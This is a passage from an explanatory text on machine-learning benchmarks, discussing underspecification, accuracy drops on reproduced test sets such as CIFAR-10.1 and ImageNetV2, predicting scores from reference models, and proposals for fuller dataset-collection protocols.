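Models can also earn the same benchmark score and behave differently on other data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (Alexander D'Amour et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source but behave differently elsewhere. Even the random numbers used at the start of training can determine which of these models a developer gets.

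An incomplete protocol can give one model several scores, because it doesn't fully specify which images to collect. Underspecification is a related problem in which several models get the same score even though they learned different things, because the test doesn't distinguish between them. Both problems can affect a person who relies on a published accuracy, since her images may come from another source and her model may be one that performs poorly on them.

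On the reproduced image test sets, underspecification had the smaller effect, at least among conventional networks. Four CIFAR-10 models scored 97.0% or 97.1% on the original test set and between 91.4% and 93.0% on CIFAR-10.1. Each lost between 4 and 6 points, but they ended up only 1.6 points apart. Network design may explain some of that spread. In their first report, Recht and colleagues noticed that making a ResNet wider helped more on the new images than making it deeper. However, the spread amounts to only 32 of 2,000 images, so it would be unwise to read much into it.

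Underspecification matters more when models learn from different data. CLIP and a ResNet-101 were equally accurate on the original ImageNet images, so their scores there gave no reason to prefer either, but CLIP was 5.8 points more accurate on ImageNetV2.

This affects the documents, often called model cards, in which developers describe what a model is for and where people shouldn't use it. Suppose developers recommend an image classifier for "photographs of everyday objects" and report an accuracy of 76%. All three ImageNetV2 samples fit that description, yet the same classifier might score anywhere from 64% to 78% on them. The recommendation may be sound, but the 76% doesn't apply to every collection that fits the description. Developers could at least report scores on several collections that fit the stated use. Readers would then see the range, but they still wouldn't know where their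 own images would fall within it.

### Rankings and reference models

The most direct reply to this argument is that researchers use benchmarks mainly to decide which of two methods is better, not to predict accuracy on new images to the nearest percentage point. The missing protocol details hardly affected that decision on the reproduced image test sets. A developer who picked the best model on the original images would have picked one of the best on the new ones.

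A stronger reply is that if the scores of conventional networks on two test sets lie on a straight line, its slope and intercept describe the effect of everything the protocol left out. Anyone can estimate both by running two well-known models on the new images. For example, one can draw a line through only AlexNet and PNASNet Large, the weakest and strongest networks in the earlier table of ImageNet scores, and use it to predict the scores of four others on ImageNetV2.

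| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Predicted on ImageNetV2 (%) | Measured on ImageNetV2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.3 | 67.0 |
| Inception v3 | 78.0 | 67.0 | 66.1 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1 | 66.0 | 65.3 |
| VGG, 19 layers | 74.2 | 62.9 | 61.9 |

Every prediction is within about 1 point of the measured score, although each model lost more than 11 points. So an old benchmark score is much more informative about a new collection once someone has measured how hard that collection is for similar models.

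However, anyone who wants the prediction needs enough labelled images to test the two reference models, and could use those images to test the model they care about directly. The method therefore saves effort mainly when there are many models to compare. It also fails for models that don't lie on the line. In this example, the line predicts an accuracy of about 65% for CLIP, but its measured accuracy was 70.1%. The ranking of the news-text taggers changed considerably because the models differed in how recent their training material was.

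### Fuller protocols

Recht and colleagues end their ImageNet paper with suggestions for people who build datasets. Some would make a collection protocol easier to repeat, and others would show how much accuracy depends on it. They don't present these suggestions as criticism of CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, whose makers worked in the late 2000s, when models made so many mistakes that a few percentage points of accuracy hardly mattered.

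They recommend that dataset builders publish all their code along with the data, because a paper can hardly list every choice. ImageNet's code would have settled one difficulty in building ImageNetV2, which was working out how ImageNet's makers set their voting thresholds. The best account is Jia Deng's doctoral thesis, which explains the method clearly but omits details such as how many images they used to calculate a threshold. But even with the same code, a later team can't recreate the original group of voters. The two teams who measured selection frequencies shared most of their code and still got 0.71 and 0.85.

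Recht and colleagues suggest giving annotators a standard test, such as a common set of images to classify, and publishing the results. A later team could then give its own annotators the same test and see how the two groups differ. Recht and colleagues did something similar when they built ImageNetV2, hiding original validation images among the candidates. But ten votes per image were too few for an accurate match, which shows that the method needs care.

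Another proposal is to build several versions of a test set with different annotation processes. This would measure how much accuracy depends on unwritten choices, though it wouldn't remove the dependence. If ImageNet had come with three validation sets, filtered strictly, moderately and loosely, everyone who published a score would have had to publish three. Readers would have known from the start that a model's accuracy could vary by more than 10 points on correctly labelled photographs. They could also have checked whether progress on the easiest version carried over to the hardest.

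Recht and colleagues also propose a "super hold-out", a hidden half of the test images, which CIFAR-10 and ImageNet lack. It would show how much of a drop in accuracy comes from tuning to the public half, which reproductions don't determine. It wouldn't measure how well a model performs on a different collection, because the hidden images would share every unwritten choice behind the public ones. A model could score the same on both halves and still lose 12 points when another team repeats the protocol.

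The last two suggestions from Recht and colleagues would change the task. Few people can tell a thousand classes apart, so builders of a dataset like ImageNet keep the images on which most annotators agree, which tends to exclude hard ones. With fewer and more distinct classes, annotators could label pictures correctly even when the object is partly hidden, badly lit or in an odd position. Builders could then include such pictures on purpose and describe what they had included. Alternatively, they could pay experts to label the test set, which is affordable because it needs far fewer labels than a training set. The training and test images would no longer come from exactly the same source, and a score would no longer estimate accuracy on more images like those in the training set. Recht and colleagues accept this because expert labels could make the test images more varied and more reliably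 labelled.
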